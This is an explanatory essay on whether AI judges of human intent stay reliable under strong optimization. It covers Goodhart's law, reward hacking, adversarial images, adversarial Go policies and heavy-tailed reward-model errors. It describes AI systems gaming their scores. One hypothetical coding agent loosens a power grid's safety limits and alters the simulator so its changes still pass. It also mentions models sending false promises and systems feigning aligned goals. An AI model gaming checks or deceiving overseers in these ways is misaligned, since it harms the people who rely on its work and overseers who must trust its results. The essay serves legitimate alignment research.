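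Evaluating an option is often easier than producing one, as with checking a finished sudoku. But this applies to typical options, and a long search can return a rare one that the judge overrates, like the shop's false promises. The argument also covers only systems slightly smarter than their evaluators. To cover much more capable systems, it has to hold again at each increase in capability.

A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, gives a reason to hope that a judge's odd errors won't matter much. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough for real use, even on images unlike their training data. The essay says that an AI system with strange motivations might be adequate in a similar way, but that relying on this with systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. Katja Grace, another AI researcher, argues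 for optimism using the example of computer-generated faces. The comparison with image classifiers is most convincing when the cases come from the world at large, as street scenes do, because they aren't selected to exploit the classifier's errors. A search for a high score, however, favors whatever the judge overrates.

One commenter suggested that a model with human values would guard against this, because people know that pushing a single aim too far tends to end badly, and a model that has learned our values should have learned that too. Used as a judge, such a model would probably reject a solar system full of tiny smiling faces. The false promise of delivery is a harder case because nothing about it looks extreme.

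Vojta Kovařík, who shared MIRI's view of the problem, was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences. He said he would be satisfied if powerful systems cared about them robustly, without also caring about other things such as accurate prediction, and without sliding into maximizing human approval. That care would also have to survive a large increase in optimization pressure, for example when someone connects the model to an agent program that works well and lets it run for a long time.

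Kovařík said he would change his mind if developers could make models that nobody can jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules), without relying on extra input and output filters. This is a reasonable test, because jailbreakers search for prompts on which the model's good behavior fails. An optimizer searches through possible outputs or plans instead, so a model might do better against one kind of search than the other.

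Yudkowsky has said that he would rather see people enhance human intelligence than build superintelligent AI from scratch. Enhanced people would not begin with superhuman moral judgment, so Barnett asked why a machine should need it. The commenter Vaniver replied that a moral and intelligent person who gained godlike power probably could destroy the world despite good intentions. Someone can be a good neighbor without being a good judge or general. Vaniver also thought that such a person's moral faculties would need to develop a lot to handle the new situation. A fixed scoring function can't develop this way because training has already determined how it will score any situation.

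How accurate the verdicts must be also depends on what the system can do. The machine learning researcher David Krueger pointed out that an AI system might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot with the same values, because a robot has many more opportunities to exploit any difference between its values and ours. Another commenter, Linch, was fairly optimistic that good judgment in text would carry over to other settings. Even if it does, the robot has more options to search, so a gap that causes no trouble in conversation may matter in a robot.

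### What everyday success is evidence of

Barnett's observations might still be indirect evidence that verdicts stay accurate under optimization. How strong this evidence is depends on how likely everyday success would have been if they don't. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(success | premise 3 is true) / P(success | premise 3 is false).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that language models had a 95% chance of doing well on everyday requests if premise 3 is true, and a 90% chance if it is false. The ratio is about 1.06. Someone who initially gave the premise a 50% probability should raise it to 51.4% after seeing models do well on everyday requests.

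Yudkowsky and Bensinger see it roughly this way. Yudkowsky says that if asked in advance whether a superintelligent machine would be good at predicting human text, he would have said yes. On his account of context change, a system that can't yet reach the strange options behaves well whether or not its goal is right.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely sided with MIRI, noted that everyday success must still be some evidence, given how people would have reacted if GPT-4 had lacked common sense. The invented numbers support his point. They give failure a 5% chance if premise 3 is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so a failure would have lowered the probability of premise 3 from 50% to 33%. A failure is much more informative than a pass when both sides expect the system to pass.

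A developer also can't build a strong case by counting successful requests. Fifty independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would give a combined ratio of about 18, but these results aren't independent. Once a model is known to handle familiar requests well, both sides expect it to handle the next one well too, so another success adds almost no evidence.

Optimists reply that 90% is too high, because the classic stories about misguided machines were themselves about ordinary requests. One is about filling a cauldron, a household chore. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a man asks a machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. Soares told an audience in 2017 that the cauldron story was "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. In an early draft of *The Value Learning Problem*, he warned that a superintelligent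 machine will act as programmed, and that a formal specification could match human intentions poorly.

A commenter called dsj remembered MIRI as claiming that nobody knew how to direct a general AI system to do simple, everyday tasks without it wanting to take over the world. He thought anyone who had believed this should change their mind considerably. If people who doubted premise 3 did expect ordinary requests to go wrong, their view might have implied only a 30% chance of everyday success. The likelihood ratio is then about 3.2, which raises the 50% to 76%.

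Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's main write-ups of the cauldron example, denies that it was a prediction of this kind. He says MIRI wanted to illustrate a gap in the theory of rational agents. Nobody could write down a simple formal description of an optimizer that would fill a bucket without major side effects. It hadn't occurred to him that anyone would care whether some program could fill a real bucket. He grants that he and Yudkowsky failed to predict such fluent models so early.

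The value of the evidence doesn't depend entirely on who is right about this, because premise 3 could be false in two ways. Trained systems might have had a notion of intent that was unreliable everywhere, even on ordinary requests, or one that was good in ordinary cases and wrong only about some of the options a strong optimizer would select. Suppose someone who doubted premise 3 considered these equally likely, and put the chance of everyday success at 30% if the notion is unreliable everywhere and 90% if it fails only under optimization. The overall chance of success is then 60%, the ratio is about 1.6, and the 50% becomes 61%.

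This helps the optimist, but mostly by making it less likely that the notion is unreliable everywhere. Failure only under optimization now accounts for three quarters of the probability that premise 3 is false, up from half. More everyday success would do little to lower the probability of that failure further.

The old stories also combined an ordinary request with a very thorough search. Large language models (LLMs) have shown, mostly without such a search, that they can handle the request, and they would take account of the wet floor and the mother's safety, which the machines in the stories ignored. Barnett limited his claim in the same way when he reviewed *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* a year later, writing that the fear of machines rigidly pursuing a flawed goal was misguided "when applied to the behavior of current LLMs". A developer who used such a model's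 judgments to choose among a million plans would be building something closer to the machines in the stories.

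## The dispute over faces: is the most face-like image a face?

People who disagree about whether machines can learn human values have argued at length about faces, partly because images are easy to check. A program can score any image for how much it resembles a face, a search can look for the highest-scoring image, and anyone can see at a glance whether the result is a face. It is harder to tell by looking whether the plan that a search over a million plans would select is what people meant.

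Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, responded to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving one thing out of a description of what people value can ruin the result. For example, a machine whose values lacked boredom might fill the future with a single perfect moment, repeated. Grace replied that by this reasoning human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet the computer-generated portraits on thispersondoesnotexist.com almost all have their features in the right places. She posted eight without picking the best, and admitted that she had once seen a face made of neon green goo.

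A person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. Grace thought systems trained on large amounts of data make smaller errors of a different kind.

### How close is close enough

Grace used the letter d for the distance between the values a system learns and the human-like values its developers trained it toward. She argued that some distance must be tolerable, since people differ from one another even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. She said d could be large because training examples are limited, or because training might produce a system that has other goals and pretends to have the right ones. She thought that if developers avoid the second problem, d could be very small and would shrink with more data. She also said she did not know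 how to describe values that are close enough to ours for training to produce them but would still be disastrous.

Whether a small d is safe depends on how one measures it. Suppose the learned score is never more than ε away from the true value, for any option at all. Then the highest-scoring option is at most 2ε worse than the best one:

true value of the chosen option ≥ its score − ε ≥ score of the best option − ε ≥ true value of the best option − 2ε.

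With this kind of closeness, no amount of searching does much harm. Tests on ordinary examples measure average error, and a low average is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the shop's predictor is off by 0.1 stars on honest replies and by 3 stars on the one reply in 10,000 that makes a false promise. Its average error is 0.1003 stars, barely more than the 0.1 it would be without the false promises.

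Critics of Grace's post accepted the reasoning about ε but expected the other kind of error. In their example, a learned score is nearly perfect in situations people understand easily, but it is also high for a machine that has tampered with the sensors people use to check on it. This error is unlike a small difference in taste between two people, because both would object to the tampering if they knew about it.

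### Three ways to ask for a face

When asked on Twitter for his reaction to Grace's post, Soares wrote, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He explained that AI systems can figure out what a face is, but that the most face-like image they can produce doesn't look much like a human face.

His phrase could refer to several operations, and much of the argument that followed was about which one he meant. The website uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator is trained to distinguish these pictures from real photographs, and the generator is trained to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the website needs only the generator. The site samples a face for each visitor by giving the generator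 new random numbers, without searching for the best face.

One commenter thought a machine learning researcher would take "most face-like" to mean the generator's output at its most probable input, which is a list of zeros. The commenter posted that output for StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of the generator, and it was a normal human face.

That test is slightly harder than it seems, because the generator produced a normal face from an input unlike those it had trained on. StyleGAN's standard input has 512 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The all-zero input is the most probable point, but almost every draw lies about √512, or 22.6, units away from it. Still, choosing that input doesn't select for a high score either. The most probable output also isn't always a good one. Another commenter pointed out that the most probable essay under a language model would be a single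 word, or, after a correction for length, the same word over and over.

The remaining operation searches all possible images for the one that gets the highest "face" score from the discriminator, or from any other classifier that outputs such a score. It does not use the generator. Soares's defenders thought he meant this operation, and one of them expected the result to be horrifying.

### Which of them matters

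The commenters on Grace's side objected that nobody makes faces by maximizing a classifier's score unless they want something horrifying. Soares's defenders answered that people avoid the method because they know it fails, and that this failure was his point. A developer who wants a really good essay needs a way to recognize one that stays reliable while a search looks for whatever it scores highest, rather than a system that can write many typical essays. The website demonstrates that a system can produce typical faces, which is a different ability from scoring extreme ones.

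The commenters who disagreed brought up diffusion models, which have largely replaced networks like StyleGAN for making pictures on request. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture remains. To get a face from a model trained on all kinds of pictures, a developer can use a classifier to steer each step. The result is roughly a sample from

P(image) × P(face | image)^s,

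where the first factor is how probable the image is under the diffusion model, the second is the classifier's confidence that it shows a face, and s is the strength of the steering. With s = 1, this is proportional to the probability of an image given that it shows a face. The classifier counts, but so does being a plausible picture.

Invented numbers can illustrate the first factor's effect. Suppose a classifier gives an ordinary portrait a 0.98 probability of being a face and a meaningless pattern 0.9999, while the diffusion model assigns the pattern a probability a million times lower than the portrait's. A search for the highest classifier score picks the pattern. At s = 1, the portrait is still about a million times as likely as the pattern, and the two become equally likely only when s reaches about 690. A commenter on Grace's side reported a similar effect in diffusion models that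 generate plans instead of pictures, where stronger steering produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

One of Soares's defenders accepted that this works for faces but doubted it would work for ambitious plans. Staying close to typical pictures does little harm when the thing you want is typical, as faces are. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, then steered toward faces by a classifier, would produce something nightmarish or nothing usable. A plan to do what nobody has managed is like a face in that experiment because the training examples don't include it. The other side replied that a planning system could train on the results of its own simulated plans, and so learn to treat new kinds of plan as typical, while developers kept improving the classifier. Whether future systems will be built this way or will maximize a score directly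 is a separate question.

Another commenter thought the two sides were answering different questions. Grace had claimed that learned models of a complicated thing don't omit important parts of it, and generated faces support that claim. She had not claimed that face classifiers could withstand a determined search. The commenter added that it wasn't obvious that safe AI needs a score that can withstand any search.

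### What the highest-scoring image looks like

In a technique called feature visualization, researchers run the search Soares described to find out what a network responds to. They start with random noise, calculate whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the chosen score, adjust all the pixels slightly, and repeat. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that the plain version of this search ends in noise and fine, repetitive patterns that mean nothing to a person but produce a strong response in the network. They got recognizable images by adding restrictions, such as penalties for fine patterns. So Soares was right about the unrestricted maximum for ordinary classifiers. The restrictions do roughly the same job as the first factor in the diffusion formula.

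If the search starts from a photograph instead of noise, it produces an adversarial image. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how a change too slight for people to notice can make a classifier highly confident in a nonsensical label. An image made to fool one classifier often fools others, which suggests that the errors aren't just accidents of one network's training. The essay also describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier only on such images, for example birds altered and labeled as bicycles, and vice versa. The classifier did well on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned from patterns that people don't see but that carry real information about what a picture shows.

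An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, also described there, shows how little we can learn about such errors from ordinary accuracy. They trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in a high-dimensional space, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million random test points. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres themselves, though none of them had appeared in the random test.

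Researchers can train a classifier against this kind of attack. Madry and colleagues used a search to alter each training image of a handwritten digit in whatever way caused the largest error, within a fixed limit. They then trained the classifier to label the altered images correctly. Attacks on the trained classifier had to make changes that people could see and understand. The search erased part of a 9's loop to turn it into a 4 or a 7, and part of an 8's left side to turn it into a 3. The changes also included some meaningless specks, and Madry and colleagues warned that other methods of attack could still succeed.

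Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did the same with photographs. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On this scale, two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. They trained classifiers to resist changes of size 1, 3 or 10, then attacked them with changes of up to 30. The altered pictures also changed the judgments of human volunteers, who saw each one for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

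The best evidence for Grace's side is that, with the right training, the images that raise a classifier's score for "dog" also look more like dogs to people. But the searches began with real pictures and could change them only by a limited amount, so they don't show what an unlimited search would find. The volunteers' responses also show that human judgment has weak spots, which a search can find by attacking a machine that classifies images as people do. A notion of intent that matched ours perfectly would presumably have such weak spots too.

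Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had disagreed about this in 2018. Yudkowsky expected networks to keep "weird squiggles", errors that a powerful intelligence could find and that more computing power would not remove. Christiano guessed that training against attacks would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the results with human volunteers as a clue in Christiano's favor. Robust classifiers generally have to be larger than ordinary ones, as he expected.

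### Image generators trained for a high score

The commenters mostly treated sampling and maximizing as alternatives. Developers of image generators now combine them by taking a diffusion model that already samples convincing pictures and training it against a reward model for images.

Developers can train an image generator to raise a reward model's score with the same reinforcement learning they use for text. A second method is possible because the reward model is itself a network. The developer calculates how each adjustable number in the generator affects the score, then changes each one in the direction that raises it. The same calculation produces adversarial images when applied to pixels instead of the generator. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) notes that existing methods of this second kind optimize only a few of the steps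 in which the model removes noise. That makes them more prone to reward hacking, and the generator learns to exploit known biases in popular reward models.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that earlier methods minimized a fixed constant minus the reward. Minimizing that difference puts no limit on the reward, so training keeps pushing for a higher score on every prompt, even when the picture is already as good as it can get.

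Over-trained image models produce pictures that are strange in recognizable ways. *GARDO* (2025) mentions extreme color saturation and visual noise. *PAST* (2026) lists distorted structures, lost detail and uniform patterns, which can appear when training puts too much weight on one signal, such as beauty or a match with the prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for beauty, human preference and matching the prompt, and found that a range of reward models gave high scores to pictures full of visible defects. Combining several reward models only partly helped. An image that all of them overrate can still get the top score, and such images are easier to find because different classifiers share errors.

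As these results show, developers do push a learned score upward to get pictures that people like better than typical ones, which undercuts the reply that nobody maximizes a classifier's score. Doing so can make a generator that once sampled good pictures produce bad ones. *GARDO* also credits recent versions of the method with strong performance. The standard protection is a penalty on KL divergence, which keeps the generator close to where it started. Like the first factor in the diffusion formula, this penalty limits how far a picture's plausibility can fall as its score rises.

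Other remedies work on the score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trains a small additional reward model on a small selected set of images to penalize defects. This made pictures noticeably more realistic in several training setups, but it addresses only a failure that people had already seen. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that building a sufficiently robust reward model is impractical because it would need a very capable network and a lot of labeled data. It instead perturbs both the images and the reward model's internal numbers when calculating how to change the generator, so that training relies less on scores that a tiny change would destroy. *PAST* adds rewards for the intermediate steps so that the final score counts for less. It reports that this reduces reward hacking, but still describes the problem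 as unresolved in these systems.

### A case from Go

Go programs can also fail against an opponent optimized to beat them, even though they think ahead, unlike image classifiers, and their goal of winning is exactly defined. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a leading program that plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that KataGo didn't detect until too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat top programs themselves.

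Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developers had already trained it on positions from the attack, which protected it against the original opponent, but a newly trained opponent beat it in 91% of games. The researchers also alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them for nine rounds, and a new attacker still won 81% of games. When they replaced the program's network with one of a different design, an attacker won 78%. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

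KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself and was clearly strong on average. It made its errors in positions that neither it nor good human players normally reach. The attackers were trained to find such positions, whereas a search for the highest-scoring reply does not target the judge's errors and finds only those that raise a reply's score.

### From faces to intent

Grace's main point applies well to requests too. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing is no more likely to miss that customers dislike being lied to than a face generator is to leave out noses. Soares's point also applies, because we can learn little from good samples, whether portraits or polite replies, about what a long search for the highest score would return.

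The pictures make the danger look greater than it is in one respect. A search over pixels can reach any image and calculate the most effective change at every step. When the shop draws a million replies from a language model and sends the highest-scoring one, it chooses only among replies the model might have written anyway. Best-of-n sampling therefore favors ordinary text, much as steered diffusion favors ordinary pictures, and it probably won't return gibberish. But it can easily return a fluent lie, because language models are trained on text that contains many of them.

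In other respects faces are the easier case. People recognize a bad face immediately, so a developer whose generator starts producing neon colors will stop the training, and one bad portrait in a million does almost no harm. A customer who reads a false delivery promise can't tell that it's false, and in a large enough plan even one such mistake could do great harm.

Training against attacks, the defense that worked best on images, is also hard to apply to intent. It relies on knowing the right answer for every altered example. This is simple with photographs, because a slightly altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. But changing one word of "your parcel may arrive by Friday" to make it "your parcel will arrive by Friday" turns an honest reply into a false promise. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected more generally that, for plans that affect the world, nobody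 can list the changes an optimizer might make, and that asking people to judge each one would be slow and would expose the training to their errors.

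## How selection for a high score finds the errors of an accurate judge

Suppose the shop scores its candidate replies with an AI judge that is right about 999 ordinary replies in 1,000 and wrongly gives top marks to the other one. The chance that at least one overrated reply is among n candidates is

1 − 0.999^n.

The chance that the candidates include at least one bad reply that the judge overrates is 9.5% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000. If no good reply scores as high, these are also the chances that the shop sends a bad reply. The judge is 99.9% accurate in all three cases. A developer who checked its marks on 500 random replies would have a 61% chance of finding no mistakes. Errors in the other direction do almost no harm, because a shop whose judge underrates one good reply in 1,000 has hundreds of others to send.

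The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, is 3.6 nats for 100 candidates and only 8.2 for 10,000. The formula follows from giving each reply the policy might write a rank u, the share of the policy's replies that score lower. A reply wins only if the other n − 1 candidates all rank below it, so best-of-n sampling multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives the formula.

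Reaching a rare error doesn't take much KL. If an error occurs in one reply in 1,000, shifting the policy to make it in every reply takes log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For an error that occurs once in a million, it takes 13.8 nats, only twice as much. Best-of-n sampling needs about 1,000 times as many candidates to find the rarer error, but training can reach it in stages. Suppose the shop picks the best of 1,000 replies to each message, retrains the policy to write like the winners, then repeats the process. An error that occurred once in a million occurs about once in 1,000 after the first round and wins on 63% of messages in the second.

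Ties would help the shop. If the judge marks out of ten and gives a ten to one good reply in five, a random choice among the tens picks an overrated reply only about once in 200. But searching beyond the first twenty or so candidates then gains almost nothing. It would also help if the errors were concentrated in one kind of message. If every overrated reply came from the 1% of messages about lost parcels, the search would never fail on the other 99%, but a search of only about 50 candidates would fail on nearly all the messages about lost parcels.

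### Four ways a measure can fail

Researchers call such failures examples of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In its basic model, someone wants states of the world with a high value on a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so they accept only states where M is above some threshold.

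In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high metric selects for both the goal and high noise, so the goal turns out lower than the metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. The players will probably be better than average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of error unavoidable because every inexact metric has it.

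Extremal Goodhart, in which the metric fails at extreme values, can happen in two ways. Sometimes the metric was too simple from the start, like a straight line fitted to the nearly straight part of a curve. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers always won may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Sometimes the relationship between the metric and the goal changes. An instrument may read wind speeds correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it. The relationship also changes in the shop, where only lies score above the best honest reply.

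Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure and so breaks its connection to the goal. Two school tests may agree because both reflect what pupils know. If a teacher drills test-taking skills, scores on both may rise while each predicts the other less well. Long support replies may satisfy customers because staff who know the details write more. In that case, padding a reply does not make customers more satisfied.

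Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In the shop, this would require a policy that pursued some other goal and deliberately wrote what the judge overrates.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat. A developer can correct for it by discounting high scores. The paper compares regressional Goodhart to estimating within the range of one's data, and extremal Goodhart to estimating beyond it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it can appear suddenly.

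These categories describe how a measure can fail, but not how often. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that value is fragile. If extreme optimization reaches options where a slightly wrong notion of value no longer correlates with the true one, the highest-scoring option is worth no more on average than a random one. Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight without an account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

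He also notes that the argument isn't specific to machines. People's values differ slightly too, so it seems to imply that most people, given enough power, would create a future worthless to everyone else. He thinks many people would do much better than that, and that asking why might show how far the argument applies to AI systems. In his example of where the argument does seem to hold, classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. The two groups have a great deal in common, but at full power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it.

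### When errors do little harm

The account Carlsmith asks for partly concerns how large a judge's errors can get. Suppose the score is X + Z, where X is the reply's true value and Z is the judge's error. Suppose X and Z are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. The variance of each, its average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely it spreads.

If a reply has a score of c, how much of it is true value? The probability of a particular split falls off as

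exp(−X²/(2 Var X) − (c − X)²/(2 Var Z)).

The most likely split makes the sum of the two penalties as small as possible, which happens when X/Var X = (c − X)/Var Z. Solving for X gives

X = c × Var X / (Var X + Var Z).

Since the distribution of X for a given score is also normal, this is the average as well as the most likely value. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the true values, 80% of any gain in score is a gain in true value. In best-of-1,000 sampling, the winner has an average score of about 3.6 and an average true value of about 2.9, in units of the true value's standard deviation (the square root of its variance). With a million candidates, the figures are about 5.4 and 4.4. More searching therefore still finds better replies, although the judge overestimates them by more.

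Gao and colleagues derived this formula as a model of regressional Goodhart. They pointed out that if regressional Goodhart were the only problem, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. In their experiments, gold reward eventually fell, so something else must have been wrong with their reward models.

### Errors with heavy tails

The benign result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. If true values and errors follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 6 is about 8,100 times as likely to come from a true value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 6. A high score therefore usually means that the reply is good and its score is somewhat too high.

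A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding some value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Such a distribution produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values aren't, a very high score usually comes from an ordinary reply with a very large error.

The table compares two imaginary judges. The true values are normally distributed with variance 1, and both judges' errors have variance 3, so each judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values. One judge's errors are normally distributed, and the other's follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

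| Score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

At scores of 2 and 3, the judge with heavy-tailed errors is better at identifying good replies, so a developer who tested both judges on ordinary replies might well prefer it. But in best-of-1,000 sampling, the winner would score about 6.5 with normal errors and have a true value of about 1.6. With heavy-tailed errors, it would typically score about 12 but have a true value of only about 0.3. As that score rises further, the average true value falls back toward zero, the average for a random reply.

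*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for a process that accepts only outcomes scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the average true value of the accepted outcomes returns to what it was without selection. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently light tails, and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

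They also studied the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy. With heavy-tailed scores, some policies can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. For the heavy-tailed errors in the table, about one reply in 900 million gets an error above 1,000. A policy that wrote such replies once in 200 messages, and was otherwise unchanged, would raise the average score by more than 5. Its KL divergence would be about 0.07 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2 sampling. True value would barely change, because the other 199 replies would be as good as before. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent, the best policy under a penalty keeps gaining true value as the developer relaxes the penalty.

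The result for heavy tails proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think score and KL would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty. They are more worried about developers who hold KL at a fixed value. Once a few extreme replies account for most of the average score, making them more extreme raises it further, and making all the other replies worse hardly lowers it.

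Limiting the score prevents this failure. A judge that marks out of ten can't give anything a thousand, though one overrated reply in 1,000 can still win if it gets the only ten. But a limit also hides real differences between extreme results. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so capped rewards would give a trading program the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (fragments of text), and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a version of Llama, Meta's language model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it.

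Random samples rarely reach the far end of a distribution, so they also searched directly for strings that Starling scored highly. The best string was so improbable that writing it just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, more than best-of-a-million sampling. This would raise the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every string, so some may score much higher.

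Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though reward models may have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors depend on true value. In their example, the judge is exactly right about very good and very bad outcomes but makes errors, averaging zero, about mediocre ones. These errors are light-tailed, but selection still favors mediocre outcomes because a large error about one of them is more common than a truly excellent outcome. They calculate that the average true value returns to zero under extreme selection. By their formulas, it should instead level off at 1, the top of the mediocre range, because the better mediocre outcomes need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. On either calculation, scores keep rising after the average true value has stopped rising.

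The false promises also show this dependence. The judge overrates those replies because they lie, and the lies also make them bad. Selection can then produce a reply worse than a random one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the difference between measure and goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a classification that doesn't require the error to be independent of the goal.

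### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which an objective would have to contain a very large number of bits of information before a very capable system could safely maximize it.

Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. Each possible outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, which represents what the designer wants. The agent doesn't know this reward and works from a proxy, which the designer fixes in advance without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns everything about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. A policy can be any way of behaving, and rewards depend only on outcomes.

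Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing an uninformed policy with an uninformed objective. An uninformed policy uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. An uninformed objective contains no information about the designer's wishes, but the agent pursues it with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in. The paper assumes that the uninformed policy yields a much higher expected true reward than the uninformed objective. A catastrophe is an expected true reward below some threshold between the two.

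Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid keeps running as it does now. Suppose its objective rewards having few outages and passing regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes. A very incompetent agent couldn't get either change accepted.

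The first theorem gives a minimum for the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, which is the number of bits that the proxy carries about what the designer wants. To avoid a catastrophe,

bits ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))].

Here v is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average true reward from maximizing the best uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. Attainability, a, is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the possible environments. The formula uses the value of a for the most attainable outcome.

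With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bracketed term is 2.33 bits. If the highest attainability of any outcome is one in a million, the designer must supply about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and one in a million is attainable, with safety and attainability independent. This is like giving every outcome a random label from one to a million, then drawing one label and making only the outcomes with that label attainable. The agent picks the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. Since the designer doesn't know which label will be drawn, the top-ranked outcome for each label must have a good chance of being safe. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits for one label. Information about outcomes with one label reveals nothing about the others, so a million labels take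 a million times as many bits.

Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan. The designer needs to tell the agent about enough good outcomes that it is likely to find an attainable one, because any single outcome will probably be out of reach.

The number of bits the objective needs depends mostly on how attainable the outcomes are. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the total only from 2.33 bits to 9.0, while making outcomes a million times less attainable raises it from 2.33 bits to about 2.3 million. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large developer could plausibly collect. If attainability were one in a trillion, the objective would need 2.3 trillion bits, far more than the 128 billion that a reward model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters can store.

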